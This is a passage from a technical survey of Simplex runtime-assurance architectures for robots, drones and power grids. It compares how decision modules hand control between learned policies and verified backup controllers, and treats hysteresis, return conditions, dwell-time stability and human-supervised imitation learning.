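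A threshold on distance alone doesn't account for where the policy would steer. Wintz and Sanfelice add a second test, based on how fast the barrier value would change if the policy were in control. Control returns to the policy if the system is far enough from danger, or if the policy would move it away from danger fast enough. The backup takes over only if the system is too close to danger and the policy would not move it away fast enough. Each test has separate thresholds for takeover and return, so each has its own hysteresis band.

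In the simulation, a point mass must stay outside a disc of radius 1 in the plane of its position and velocity. Based on the barrier value alone, the backup takes over about 0.1 from the edge of the disc and returns control about 0.7 from it. At 2.4 s the module returns control before the mass is that far away, because the policy is about to steer away from the disc. The same test would help a rover close to one wall of a 1.5 m corridor. If the policy proposed steering towards the middle quickly enough, it would regain control, and the clearance in the middle would be enough for it to stay in control. The policy of the drone at the wall would not regain control early, because it still proposes flying into the wall.

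### Bands on learned risk scores

Some systems have no obvious distance to measure, so designers train a network to estimate how likely the policy is to make a mistake. The best-measured example is interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying a human supervisor, who takes over when the robot is likely to make a mistake. The human acts as the backup, although nobody has proven that the human is safe. Frequent switching is a problem because every handover interrupts the supervisor's other work.

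An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold, and uses this prediction to switch control in both directions. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) found that SafeDAgger often returned control too early, after very short interventions. They made two changes to the return condition. First, LazyDAgger compares the robot's proposed action directly with the human's, which it can observe while the human is in charge. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) notes that this prevents the classifier's errors from affecting the return. Second, LazyDAgger returns control only when the difference falls below β_R, which is stricter than the takeover threshold, β_H.

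Hoque and colleagues counted switches in both directions and compared them with SafeDAgger's:

| Task | Return threshold β_R | Reduction in switches |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, simulated running robot | β_H / 10 | 79% |
| Walker2D, simulated two-legged robot | β_H / 10 | 56% |
| Ant, simulated four-legged robot | β_H / 2 | 46% |
| Smoothing and folding fabric, real robot arm | β_H | 60% (from 53 to 21) |

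The last row is the most informative because the two thresholds were equal in the fabric task, so the reduction there came from comparing the actions directly, not from a gap between thresholds. The simulations did have a gap, but they changed other things too. LazyDAgger added random noise to the supervisor's actions during training, and its takeover threshold was tuned separately from SafeDAgger's. When the researchers varied both thresholds in simulation, the return threshold affected the supervisor's workload less than the takeover threshold did. These experiments therefore support an accurate return test more strongly than a wide gap between thresholds.

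On the real robot, the average intervention grew from about 1.3 human actions to 4.1. The robot completed the task in eight of ten trials, compared with two of ten under SafeDAgger, where short interventions often left the robot to run out of its 15 permitted actions. Successful trials end sooner and leave fewer opportunities to switch, so the switching rate per action fell by about 37%, compared with 60% for total switches. The human performed 43 actions instead of 34, and therefore saved time overall only if each switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action.

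This return test would work poorly in a Simplex system whose backup ignores the mission. The module could compare the two controllers' actions at any time, since the backup is a program, but the backup's actions will often differ from those of a policy that is flying safely towards its destination. If return required matching actions, a drone whose backup hovers might never give control back to the policy. The score therefore has to estimate danger rather than disagreement with the backup.

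The width formula does not apply to a learned score either, because nobody knows how fast the score can change. A network's estimate may jump from safe to unsafe between two checks while the machine barely moves. The designer therefore has to choose the band from recorded runs. Hoque and colleagues had to repeat their experiments for every new pair of thresholds. An inaccurate score does little harm if it only affects the return and a proven takeover test stays active.

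## Checking recoverability before the return

The takeover test limits the harm from a poor decision to return control, but the published switching logic skips that test at the step when the policy regains control.

### The first action after a return

In the two-state machine of Phan and colleagues, the module checks only the return condition while the backup is in charge. When that condition holds, the policy's first action goes to the actuators untested, and the takeover test resumes one step later. If that first action takes the system out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over in a state from which nobody has proven that it can keep the system safe.

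Phan and colleagues close the gap with a requirement on the return condition. Whenever it holds in a state *s*, the takeover condition must be false in *s* for every possible action *a*:

return(*s*) ⇒ not takeover(*s*, *a*), for all *a*.

The rover's distance threshold meets this easily, because even at top speed the rover takes several steps to trigger a takeover.

Their statement that the choice of return condition does not affect safety therefore holds only for conditions that meet this requirement, and one of their own conditions may not meet it. According to the appendix, the module in their inverted-pendulum study simulates the policy for ten steps and returns control if it finds no safety violation. But a state can be within the safety limits without being recoverable. The limits allow the pendulum to lean by up to 15°, but the backup's proven region excludes a motionless pendulum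 that leans by 10° at the centre of the track. Under the rule in the appendix, the policy could regain control and immediately take the pendulum out of the proven region. The main text describes the rule as a check for takeovers, so the appendix may just be loosely worded.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) use the same logic to control the voltage in a small power grid. They also say that the return condition does not affect safety, although their condition puts no limit on what the policy's first action could do.

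The simplest remedy is to run the takeover test at the return as well. This requires one more evaluation of a test the module already has, and the safety proof then holds for any return condition. The module must apply the exact action it tested, because running a stochastic policy again may produce a different one.

The extra test depends on the accuracy of its model. If the real rover brakes less sharply than the model assumes, the takeover test is wrong at the return and at every later step under the policy. A cautious return rule cannot correct this error, but it can reduce how often the machine comes back to the edge of the region, where the error matters. The same is true of late takeovers, like those that caused the crashes in the drone simulations by Desai and colleagues. The return condition therefore affects safety in systems with either problem.

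Delay also complicates return tests that predict the policy's behaviour. In the power-grid experiments, the network ran on an off-campus computer. Sending it the state and receiving an action took 4.34 ms, longer than the 3.2 ms control period, so every action arrived one step late. The takeover test can still work because it checks the action that has arrived against the current state. A return test that simulates the policy must also simulate the delay.

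### Returning only where no command is dangerous

SOTER's return rule meets the strongest form of the requirement. It returns control only in the inner set, where no commands can cause a violation within two decision periods (2Δ). The guarantee therefore holds for any network, including one that acts at random or that an attacker controls.

Desai and colleagues call a system well-formed if it satisfies these conditions:

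- The decision module runs every Δ seconds. Both controllers run at least that often and write to the same outputs.
- If the backup starts anywhere in the safe set, it keeps the system there forever.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup brings the system into the inner set within a finite time and then keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From anywhere in the inner set, the system stays in the safe set for 2Δ, whatever commands it receives.

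The second condition requires the safe set to be a recoverable region. The last condition makes the return safe. The module checks again within Δ of the return, and if a violation is then possible within the next 2Δ, it switches to the backup, which runs at least once in the Δ that remains. The 2Δ therefore covers both the wait for the next check and the wait for the backup to act. SOTER also starts with the backup in control, so the policy's first action has to pass the same test.

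The third condition guarantees that the policy eventually regains control, and the safety proof does not use it. The condition rules out a backup that brakes and then stays too close to the obstacle to return control. The system has to remain in the inner set for at least Δ because it could otherwise pass through the set between two checks.

On a course of four waypoints, the simulated drone took 10 s on average with the PX4 autopilot alone, but it sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 s with SOTER and 24 s with the backup alone, so SOTER kept about 70% of the time PX4 saved over the backup. PX4 is a conventional controller, and SOTER would presumably have kept less of that saving with a learned policy that made more mistakes.

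The advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the 104 hours of simulated flight. If the backups' share was close to 4%, the 109 takeovers averaged about 2.3 minutes each, much longer than a drone needs to fly clear of an obstacle. Desai and colleagues gave the drone separate backups for obstacle avoidance, route planning and battery charge, and the battery backup may explain the long average. It lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and control returns only when the charge exceeds 85%. In this case, the third condition holds only if something recharges the drone after it lands.

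### Simulating the policy before the return

Phan and colleagues object that SOTER's rule is too conservative because it ignores what the policy would actually do. In their pendulum and insulin studies, the module simulates the policy from the current state:

1. It computes the policy's action and checks whether that action would trigger a takeover.
2. It uses the model to predict the state after the action.
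3. It repeats both steps until it has looked *T* steps ahead.

Control returns if none of the simulated actions would trigger a takeover. Both studies used *T* = 10.

If the model is exact and the policy is deterministic and unchanged, the policy will act as it did in the simulation and keep control for at least *T* + 1 steps. The simulation includes the policy's first action, so it also checks the return itself. Testing only the action that the policy will take falls short of the formal requirement but is enough for safety.

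The simulation can be short because the takeover test may cover a much longer period. In the insulin study, the backup can only switch the pump off, and insulin already delivered keeps acting. To decide whether a state is recoverable, the module simulates the patient with the pump off until blood glucose starts to rise, which shows that it has passed its lowest point. Simulating ten steps of the policy without this test could miss the harm from an overdose.

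The rule can also keep a bad policy from regaining control for a long time. The pendulum's undertrained network took an unrecoverable action in 976 of 1,000 test runs. When Phan and colleagues ran it with a backup and retrained it during takeovers, the backup intervened in 28 of 2,000 runs. It was in control for 4,477 steps in total, an average of about 160 in each of those 28 runs, which lasted at most 500 steps. Presumably the simulation kept predicting another takeover until retraining improved the network.

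Randomness weakens the guarantee. Suppose each action a policy chooses has a 5% chance of triggering a takeover. A single simulation of 11 actions will contain no takeover 57% of the time, but a policy that passes this check still has a 43% chance of triggering one during its first 11 real steps. Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the simulation with a probabilistic model checker, which computes the chance of a takeover over all possible outcomes, but they warn that this may require a lot of computation.

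The result also goes out of date if the policy changes. Damare and colleagues, who likewise retrain their network during takeovers, found that retraining finished on average 0.285 ms after the return condition first held. The delay did no harm because their return condition does not depend on the network. But a simulation would have tested a slightly different network from the one that took control. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the weights before the simulation starts.

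Model errors grow as the simulation gets longer. If a rover is on a slope that accelerates it by 0.1 m/s² and the model omits the slope, the predicted position is wrong by 0.5 mm after one step of 0.1 s and by 5 cm after ten. The takeover test looks only one step ahead, so the usual result is an early takeover rather than a collision. The module also has to predict what the sensors will read along the simulated path. The rover has no map, which may be why Phan and colleagues gave the rover a distance threshold instead.

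### Both rules applied to the same rover

Suppose the same rover stands still 0.25 m from a long wall. It must be able to stop 0.21 m from the wall, and it can accelerate or brake at 1.6 m/s². The module checks every 0.1 s.

SOTER's rule covers the worst commands for two periods, which here means full acceleration towards the wall. After 0.2 s the rover would have covered 3.2 cm, would be moving at 0.32 m/s, and would need another 3.2 cm to stop. Control can therefore return only at 0.274 m or more, and at 0.25 m the backup stays in control whatever command the policy would issue.

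Under the simulation rule, if the policy would drive directly away from the wall, the distance to the wall grows at least as fast as the stopping distance, so no takeover occurs in the simulation and control returns to the policy. If the policy would accelerate towards the wall, its second action would trigger a takeover, so the backup keeps control.

At 0.5 m the comparison changes:

| Distance from wall | Policy's direction | SOTER's rule | Simulation with *T* = 10 |
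|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | Away from the wall | Backup stays | Policy returns |
| 0.25 m | Towards the wall | Backup stays | Backup stays |
| 0.5 m | Away from the wall | Policy returns | Policy returns |
| 0.5 m | Towards the wall | Policy returns | Backup stays |

In the last row, SOTER's rule returns control to the policy, and the backup takes over again 0.3 s later. The simulation prevents this handover because the policy's fifth simulated action would trigger a takeover. SOTER's rule is therefore more conservative than the simulation close to the wall, but it can be more permissive farther away. With the rover's usual threshold of 0.81 m, the backup would stay in control in all four cases.

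A simulation cannot show a takeover that would happen beyond its horizon. The earlier drone flies towards a wall at 1 m/s, so a simulation of ten 0.1 s steps covers only 1 m of flight. The backup would fly the drone back to about 2 m from the wall, where the simulation would show no takeover. The policy would then regain control and fly the drone towards the wall again. This cycle would take about 2.2 s, roughly the same as with a hysteresis band 1 m wide.

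### Deriving both conditions from one barrier certificate

Damare and colleagues derive the takeover and return conditions from the same barrier certificate, *h*, which is positive wherever they have proven the backup safe. For the takeover, the module predicts *h* one control period ahead from its current value and derivatives, then subtracts the prediction's largest possible error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less. It also takes over if a variable such as the voltage could leave its operating range during that period, because the error bound is valid only within that range.

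Control returns when

*h* ≥ *m* · η · |d*h*/d*t*|,

where η is the control period and *m* is a number of steps that the designer chooses. In other words, *h* would take at least *m* steps to reach zero at its current rate of change. A second test requires every state variable to be at least *m* worst-case steps from its operating limits.

The current rate is presumably the rate under the backup, since the formula contains no action from the policy. That rate can be very misleading. For example, suppose a rover's *h* is its distance from an obstacle minus both its stopping distance and a margin. While the backup brakes at full strength, *h* stays constant and its rate of change is zero. The first test therefore holds for any *m* right after the takeover, however small *h* is. The second test would block some of these returns, but it does not check whether the policy's next action is recoverable,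 so a design that uses this rule needs the extra takeover test at the return.

Damare and colleagues call their rule heuristic. They note that using a worst-case rate of change would guarantee *m* steps without a takeover but might leave the backup in charge for longer than desired. Mehmood and colleagues use a worst-case rule for groups of robots. Control returns when *h* exceeds *m* times the largest drop that any actions could cause in one step from the current state. They conclude that no takeover can follow for at least *m* steps.

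That conclusion holds only if the largest drop stays the same, but it can grow in their flocking example. Suppose two robots are at rest, *h* is 3.1 and *m* is 3. The largest drop is 1.0 per step, so control returns. If both robots then accelerate towards each other at the full 5 m/s², *h* falls to 1.93 after one step and 0.37 after two. By then the largest drop has risen to 1.84, so the backup takes over at the second check. Damare and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not account for the approximation error, which their own takeover test includes. In the flocking simulation, with 15 robots over 50 s, the backups were nevertheless in control only 2.47% of the time.

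The power-grid experiments measured how *m* affects the length of a takeover. The network had to keep the output of a solar inverter within 3% of 480 V, and in normal test runs it never triggered a takeover. The researchers therefore searched 100,000 starting states per grid for small disturbances that would make the network choose an unrecoverable action. They found between five and eight per grid. The table gives the average number of control steps from takeover to return:

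| Grid | Disturbances found | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 8 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Solar panels and diesel generator, disconnected | 6 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Solar panels, diesel generator and battery, disconnected | 5 | 8 | 14 | 19 |

Each step lasts 3.2 ms, so even the longest average takeover is 61 ms. The total time under the backup matches one takeover per disturbance, which suggests that the controllers did not alternate at any setting. The experiment therefore shows how much a larger *m* prolongs the backup's control, but not whether it prevents chattering. The longer takeovers did help the retraining. The retrained networks still failed from some starting states with *m* = 2, but from none with *m* = 3 or 4.

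These experiments also give an idea of how much model error a real design might tolerate. When a controller kept raising the voltage, the backup controller took over about three steps before a violation, at a voltage 0.46% below the limit. The researchers derived the test from a simplified model whose voltages, in the same grid, differed from the detailed simulator's by at most 0.08%. The proof does not account for this difference, but the 0.46% margin was several times larger.

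### Testing every proposal

A system can also work without a return condition. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a decision module that stores a sequence of commands. At each step the policy proposes a new sequence, and if it is safe, the module replaces the stored sequence with it. The module then sends the first stored command to the actuators and deletes it from the sequence. When only one command is left, the module repeats it, so a safe sequence has to end in something the machine can continue indefinitely, such as standing still. A rejection doesn't affect later proposals, so the policy regains control as soon as it proposes a safe sequence.

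Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper both test the policy and the backup together. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy's next action followed by the backup, and allows the action if the backup can still bring the machine to a state where it can stay safe. Gatekeeper simulates a longer stretch under the policy before the backup takes over. The machine commits to the combined path if it is safe, and otherwise continues along the last path that passed. Neither method needs a map of the whole recoverable region, because the simulated backup path shows that the particular state is recoverable.

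These methods return control as early as safety allows, so they leave no gap between the conditions for takeover and return. The backup's behavior largely determines whether the controllers then alternate. If the backup retreats, as in the wall example, they chatter just as they do with a single threshold, because after one step back the module accepts the same command again.

If the backup only brakes, the alternation between policy and backup eventually stops. For example, suppose the rover is at rest 0.25 m from the wall and the policy always proposes full acceleration towards it. The module allows one step of acceleration, then rejects the next and brakes. Each such burst moves the rover 1.6 cm closer to the wall. After two bursts, the rover is 0.218 m away, which is too close for a third, so the module rejects all further proposals of full acceleration towards the wall. If the policy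 then proposes driving away, it regains control immediately. With a distance threshold, it would have to wait for the backup to move the rover into open space.

Testing each proposed action helps when the learned policy changes its proposed action near an obstacle. Otherwise, the machine either stands still or alternates between the two controllers, and the test needs a further rule to prevent rapid switching.

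### Synthesising the switching logic

The methods so far mostly assume that engineers have already found a recoverable region. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that computes one automatically and enlarges it while the machine runs. The method starts from two hybrid automata, one describing the machine and the other the backup. A hybrid automaton is a model that combines distinct modes, such as climbing and descending, with equations for how the system moves in each mode. The safety rules may include deadlines, such as getting back into lane within five seconds of leaving it.

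The software computes every state that the system can reach under the backup controller from a given set of starting states. If the computation stops finding new states and all the states found are safe, they form the first recoverable region. The module then tests the policy's proposed action against this region in every control cycle, whichever controller acted last, so it also checks the first action after a return.

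The first region is often too small because the computation has to overestimate where the system can go. So when the policy proposes an action that leads outside the region, the software checks whether it can prove that the backup would be safe from the new state. If so, it adds the state to the region. Otherwise, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and adds the patch to the backup.

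Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a single quantity, *x*, which must stay between −3 and 8. In each cycle it rises by 2 or falls by 1, and the policy's goal is to keep it as high as possible. The first region runs from −1 to 2. When the policy's next command would raise *x* from 2 to 4, the software proves that the backup could bring *x* down again and extends the region to 4. At 6, the original backup would let *x* rise past the limit. The software finds a patch of two downward commands, which extends the region to 6, and a second repair extends it to 8.

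The larger region improves performance but may not reduce alternation. Suppose the policy always proposes going up. With the first region, *x* goes from 2 to 1 to 0 under the backup and back to 2 under the policy. With the final region, *x* goes from 8 to 7 to 6 and back to 8. The average rises from 1 to 7, but the controllers switch just as often. A policy that steered *x* toward about 4 would benefit more, because it would stop triggering takeovers once the region included the values it needed. Enlarging the region therefore ends the alternation when the takeovers were unnecessary, but not when the policy keeps proposing actions that would cross a real safety limit.

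### What the checks cost to compute

The approaches differ in how much work they leave until the machine is running:

| Approach | Computed in advance | Computed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER, Desai and colleagues | The backup, and the states from which a violation is possible within 2Δ | Whether the current state is in the inner set |
| Simulation with *T* = 10, Phan and colleagues | In the pendulum study, the recoverable region | 11 network outputs and takeover tests, and the model steps between them |
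| Barrier certificate, Damare and colleagues | A polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, and its error bounds | The polynomial's value and rate of change |
| Synthesised logic, Maderbacher and colleagues | The first recoverable region | Reachable states for one control cycle, plus longer proofs when the region grows |

Few papers report how long these checks take. Damare and colleagues say that evaluating a polynomial takes much less computation than computing reachable sets, but they give no run time for their switching test, which ran in a simulator with a 3.2 ms control period. In the insulin study, a return check runs 11 takeover tests, each with its own simulation, so it takes many times as much computation as a takeover check.

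Maderbacher and colleagues warn that most machines lack the computing power to extend the region within a control cycle. The backup can then take over, and the software can store the new state to analyse later.

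## Minimum times between switches

Some of the return tests described so far can hand control back one step after a takeover. To prevent this, the decision module can start a timer when the backup takes over and block any return until a set time has passed. If that time is 5 s and the module checks every 0.1 s, takeovers happen at most once every 5.1 s, or about 700 times an hour. This limit holds whether noise, opposed controllers or a repeated mistake causes the takeovers. A timer needs no model of the machine, whereas a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time only if the machine moves no faster than the designer assumed.

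When the timer runs out, the module still has to check the return condition and apply the takeover test to the policy's first action. Morse describes a way to fit slow computations into the wait. If choosing the next controller takes τ_C seconds, the module takes its measurements τ_C seconds before the timer runs out, so they are no older than necessary when it acts on them. A return test that simulates the policy could also run at the end of the wait.

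### Minimum and average dwell time

A system has a minimum dwell time τ_D if any two consecutive switches are at least τ_D apart. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, introduced a weaker condition. A system has an average dwell time τ_a if the number of switches in any interval of length *t* is at most

N₀ + *t*/τ_a.

The constant N₀, called the chatter bound, allows occasional bursts of switching. With τ_a = 10 s and N₀ = 3, the system can switch controllers three times within one second, but no more than nine times in any minute.

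Both conditions come from the study of stability. A controller is stable if it brings the machine to its target, such as a hover point or a planned path, and keeps it there. Two controllers that are each stable can still drive the machine away from the target if the module switches between them at the wrong moments. Waiting long enough between switches prevents this, and the theory gives a wait that is sufficient.

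### How slow is slow enough

The proof gives each controller an energy function, also known as a Lyapunov function. This function of the state is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls for as long as its controller is in charge. For a pendulum slowed by friction, a function closely related to its mechanical energy would do. Two numbers describe the pair of controllers:

- The decay rate λ: while a controller is in charge, its own energy function shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ*t*).
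- The jump factor μ: at a switch, the energy according to the new controller's function is at most μ times the energy according to the old one's.

A switch changes the function used to measure the machine's distance from the target, so the measured distance may increase even though the machine's state does not jump.

Suppose the controllers switch *N* times in *t* seconds. The decay multiplies the energy by at most e^(−λ*t*), and the switches multiply it by at most μ^*N*, so

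*V*(*t*) ≤ μ^*N* · e^(−λ*t*) · *V*(0).

The average dwell time limits *N* to N₀ + *t*/τ_a. Substituting this gives

*V*(*t*) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln μ/τ_a − λ)*t*) · *V*(0).

The energy falls to zero if the exponent is negative, which requires

τ_a > ln μ / λ.

The average time between switches must be long enough for the controllers to remove the energy that a switch may add. If a switch can double the energy and each controller halves it every second, that average must exceed one second. A burst of switches makes the swings larger by the factor μ^(N₀), but they still die out afterwards. If one energy function works for both controllers, then μ = 1, so ln μ = 0 and the system is stable however fast it switches.

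### The takeover cannot wait

In the problems Hespanha and Morse had in mind, the module may keep any controller in charge for any length of time, but a Simplex system must be able to remove the learned policy at any moment. If the policy had to stay in charge for two seconds and proposed an unrecoverable action after 0.3 s, the module would have to either end the stay early or allow the action and invalidate the safety proof. Hespanha and Morse warn of a similar danger in nonlinear systems, where the state can grow without limit before a forced stay ends. For example, if a quantity grows at a rate equal to its square, no fixed stay is short enough for every starting value, because the quantity becomes infinite after one second if it starts at 1 and after a tenth of a second if it starts at 10.

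The backup therefore has to do all the waiting. Each cycle contains one takeover and one return, so it must last at least 2τ_a on average. If the policy runs for *a* seconds before the next takeover, the backup has to supply the other 2τ_a − *a*. The policy's share of the time is then at most

*a* / (2τ_a).

If the backup controller has to take over again soon after every return, the learned policy spends very little time in control. The timer hardly affects a policy that usually runs for much longer than 2τ_a.

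In *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, Kloos and Majumdar (2013) prove this limit and treat the problem as a game. An adversary chooses how many steps the untrusted controller runs before a forced takeover, and the decision module then chooses how many steps the backup stays in control. The module wins if the resulting sequence has the required average dwell time.

### Two stable controllers that diverge together

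Kloos and Majumdar study a machine that gets a new controller and keeps the old one as a backup. The new controller corresponds to the learned policy, although both controllers in their examples are simple linear formulas. Each is stable by itself, but only the old one is proven safe.

In their main example, the state has two components, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The backup moves the state clockwise round a circle, and the new controller moves it clockwise round an ellipse twice as long in the *x*₁ direction as in the *x*₂ direction. Under either controller, each turn takes 2π ≈ 6.3 time units and the orbit shrinks by about 6% per turn, so either one alone slowly brings the state to the target at the centre. The module checks eight times per turn.

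An artificial safety rule requires the backup to be in charge whenever the state crosses the positive half of the *x*₁ axis. With a naive return rule, the module hands control back to the new controller as soon as the safety rule allows. In simulation, the new controller ran 75.4% of the time and the system never broke the safety rule, but the state moved farther and farther from the target, reaching beyond 100. Under either controller alone, it stayed within about 10.

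The state diverges because the two orbits have different shapes. The safety rule forces a takeover near the long end of the ellipse, where the state is far from the centre. The backup then moves the state along part of the circle, at almost the same distance from the centre. When the new controller resumes, the state is nearer the narrow side of the ellipse but still far out, so it follows a larger ellipse. In the worst case, a single takeover and return doubles the size of the ellipse, which the 6% shrinkage per turn cannot offset.

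The safety rule in this example does not limit the distance from the target, so the takeover test does not limit the size of the swings, although it would in a system with a bounded recoverable region.

### A return rule that counts steps

The energy functions here are *x*₁² + *x*₂² for the backup and *x*₁² + 4*x*₂² for the new controller, and both shrink at a rate of λ = 1/50. As written, the second can be four times the first, so μ = 4. Halving the second function leaves its decay rate unchanged and reduces the largest jump in either direction to a factor of 2. The bound is then

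τ_a > 50 ln 2 ≈ 34.7 time units,

or 44.1 control steps, which Kloos and Majumdar round up to 45.

Their simplest rule keeps the backup in charge for 2 × 45 − 1 = 89 steps after every takeover, regardless of the state. Even if the new controller lasts only one step each time, a cycle then takes 90 steps and contains two switches, which meets the required average of 45 steps per switch.

An adaptive version also counts the steps that the new controller ran and deducts them from the next wait. If the new controller regularly lasts seven steps, the backup stays for 83 steps. The module needs only a small counter and a fixed amount of computation per step. The deduction has a limit, because the new controller could fail immediately after its next return. With N₀ = 2, a takeover, a return and another takeover must span at least 45 steps, so the backup stays for at least 44 steps however well the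 new controller did before. With N₀ = 3, the backup can return control after a single step if the new controller's previous run was long.

The adaptive rule made the system stable again, but the new controller's share of the time fell from 75.4% to 6.3%. The required dwell time causes most of that drop. In this system, the new controller runs for at most seven steps before a forced takeover, and a cycle lasts at least 90 steps, so no rule with the same average dwell time could give it more than 7/90 of the time, or 7.8%. Kloos and Majumdar's rule achieves about 80% of that limit.

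A rule with a shorter dwell time could do far better here. Suppose the module always returned control after exactly four steps, which is half a turn. The state would then be at the opposite point of the ellipse, so the new controller would continue on a slightly smaller copy of the same ellipse for four steps until the next forced takeover. The new controller would be in charge half the time, and the state would move 6% closer to the target in every cycle. The bound requires 45 steps because it allows for switches at the worst possible moments, which this rule avoids by using the exact period of the motion to time its switches.

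### Why waiting cost so little on the bicycle

In Kloos and Majumdar's second example, the controllers keep a simulated bicycle upright. The system is safe while the control signal, a torque, stays between −100 and 100. The backup stays within this limit over a larger set of states, but the new controller takes less computation and is more precise in practice. The module checks every millisecond, and the researchers set the average dwell time to 27 ms.

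Without disturbances, the system switched only once before the new controller took charge permanently. To make it switch repeatedly, the researchers disturbed the bicycle every 0.2, 0.5 or 1 s. Under the switching rule, the new controller was then in charge 71% to 82% of the time. This was more than 99% of the time that the bicycle spent in states where the new controller was safe to use. No run exceeded the torque limit.

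| | Circle and ellipse | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Required average time between switches | 45 steps | 27 steps (27 ms) |
| Shortest average cycle, 2τ_a | 90 steps | 54 ms |
| What limits the new controller's runs | A takeover within 7 steps | A disturbance every 200 to 1,000 ms |
| New controller's share of the time | 6.3% | 71–82% |
| Compared with the possible share | About 80% of the limit for that dwell time | Over 99% of the time it was safe to use |

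The difference comes from how the shortest cycle compares with the time between takeovers. In the first example, the controllers take about eight turns to reduce the energy substantially, but the safety rule forces a takeover in every turn. The backup has to stay in control long after the danger has passed. On the bicycle, the disturbances were much farther apart than 54 ms. If each caused one takeover, the backup was in control for about 35 ms at a time with the most frequent disturbances and almost 300 ms with the least frequent. The adaptive rule required only 26 ms after a long run, so the timer had usually run out before the bicycle was ready for the backup to return control.

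The printed figures for the bicycle are inconsistent. The paper gives λ ≈ 17.9 per second and μ ≈ 2.6, but with these values the formula requires 54 ms instead of 27 ms. The printed controllers also cannot reduce any energy function as fast as this λ implies, because their slowest motions limit the decay to about 4 per second for the backup and 2 for the new controller. Without disturbances, however, the function *x*₁² + 4*x*₁*x*₂ + 20*x*₂² decreases under both controllers, so this bicycle would be stable with no minimum time between switches. The experiment is good evidence that a short timer does little harm when takeovers are rare, but it does not test whether the timer was necessary.

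Kloos and Majumdar also point out that a timer is unnecessary when the required average time between switches is much shorter than the interval between checks. The module then cannot switch fast enough to destabilise the system.

### Hold times on a simulated multicopter

Timers can also reduce switching in systems that do not need them for stability. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadcopter whose neural network chooses among 81 sets of controller gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors. Because all 81 sets share one energy function, the tracking error stays within proven bounds whatever the network chooses and however often it switches, as long as the model is exact and the motors stay within their limits.

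The network originally had to keep each choice for at least 0.10 s. The researchers lengthened this hold without retraining the network and compared its hovering error with that of one fixed, middle set of gains, over 40 new scenarios:

| Minimum hold | Reduction in hovering error against fixed gains | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 18.65% (about 2.5 mm) | Baseline |
| 0.20 s | 16.59% (about 2.2 mm) | 46% less |
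| 0.50 s | Much smaller | Reduced further |

Doubling the hold halves the network's opportunities to switch, so 46% fewer switches means the network used about the same proportion of its opportunities. Almost half the switches could therefore be eliminated with a 0.3 mm loss of accuracy. Networks trained with the longer holds might have lost less accuracy.

These figures do not show how much performance is lost by making a learned policy wait for a backup. Every set of gains steers the quadcopter toward the same hover point, so during a hold it continues its task with slightly outdated gains. A backup that brakes or retreats stops the task. The quadcopter can also apply its timer to every switch, because no switch is urgent.

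Tsai and colleagues also trained a network on 81 other sets of gains. Each set was stable by itself, but the researchers found no energy function that all of them shared. This network flew safely under normal conditions, but with a 60 ms sensing delay it stayed safe in only 2% of runs, compared with 100% for the certified gains. The 81 sets also covered a wider range of gains, which may itself have increased sensitivity to delay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching.

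### A minimum time for human supervisors

Work on robot fleets has used a timer on the backup alone, which is what a Simplex system needs. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies many robots that share one learned policy and a few human supervisors. The system ranks the robots by how much they need help and assigns supervisors to the most urgent. Once a supervisor starts to operate a robot remotely, they must continue for a minimum time, which the researchers added to reduce rapid switching between robot and human. After that, the supervisor stays only if the robot's need is still high enough.

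The researchers used a minimum of five steps in simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, and three steps with four real robot arms and two people. In simulation, where trained programs stood in for the people, they also tried minimums of 1, 20, 50, 100 and 500 steps. The fleet earned more reward per unit of supervisor time with a minimum of five steps than with any of the others.

Supervisors handed control back too early when the minimum was one step. When the minimum was long, they kept operating robots that no longer needed them while other robots stood idle. The policy probably also learned less from very long interventions, because these mostly covered situations the supervisor had created rather than those where the policy had trouble.

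Hoque and colleagues assume that a supervisor can switch between robots instantly, so the advantage of a five-step minimum over a one-step minimum comes entirely from better interventions, not from time saved on handovers. People need time to understand a new robot's situation, which would presumably favour a longer minimum. The best value also depends on the tasks and the ratio of robots to supervisors. When a single robot has its own backup, no other robot is waiting for help, so a long stay under backup control does less harm.

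### Where a timer falls short

A timer runs for the same length of time whatever caused the takeover. On Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, a five-second timer would have kept the backup controller in control for five seconds because of the 50 ms false alarm. For the drone in front of the wall, the same timer is too short. The drone retreats 5 m, flies back and triggers another takeover about ten seconds after the last. The timer reduces takeovers from 18,000 an hour to about 360, but the drone still never reaches its destination.

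The stability proof also has requirements that most learned policies don't meet. Kloos and Majumdar assume that the new controller is stable and that only its safety is in doubt, but engineers rarely have an energy function to show that a neural network is stable. They could instead measure the energy with the backup's function throughout. The energy would then not jump at switches, but it might rise while the policy was in control. If it grew no faster than e^(*gt*), the backup would need more than *ga*/λ seconds to undo a policy run of *a* seconds. With *g* = 0.5 and λ = 1 per second, a ten-second run would require a wait of more than five seconds. For an untrusted network, *g* has to cover the worst commands the network could issue, so the calculated wait may be much longer than the machine needs.

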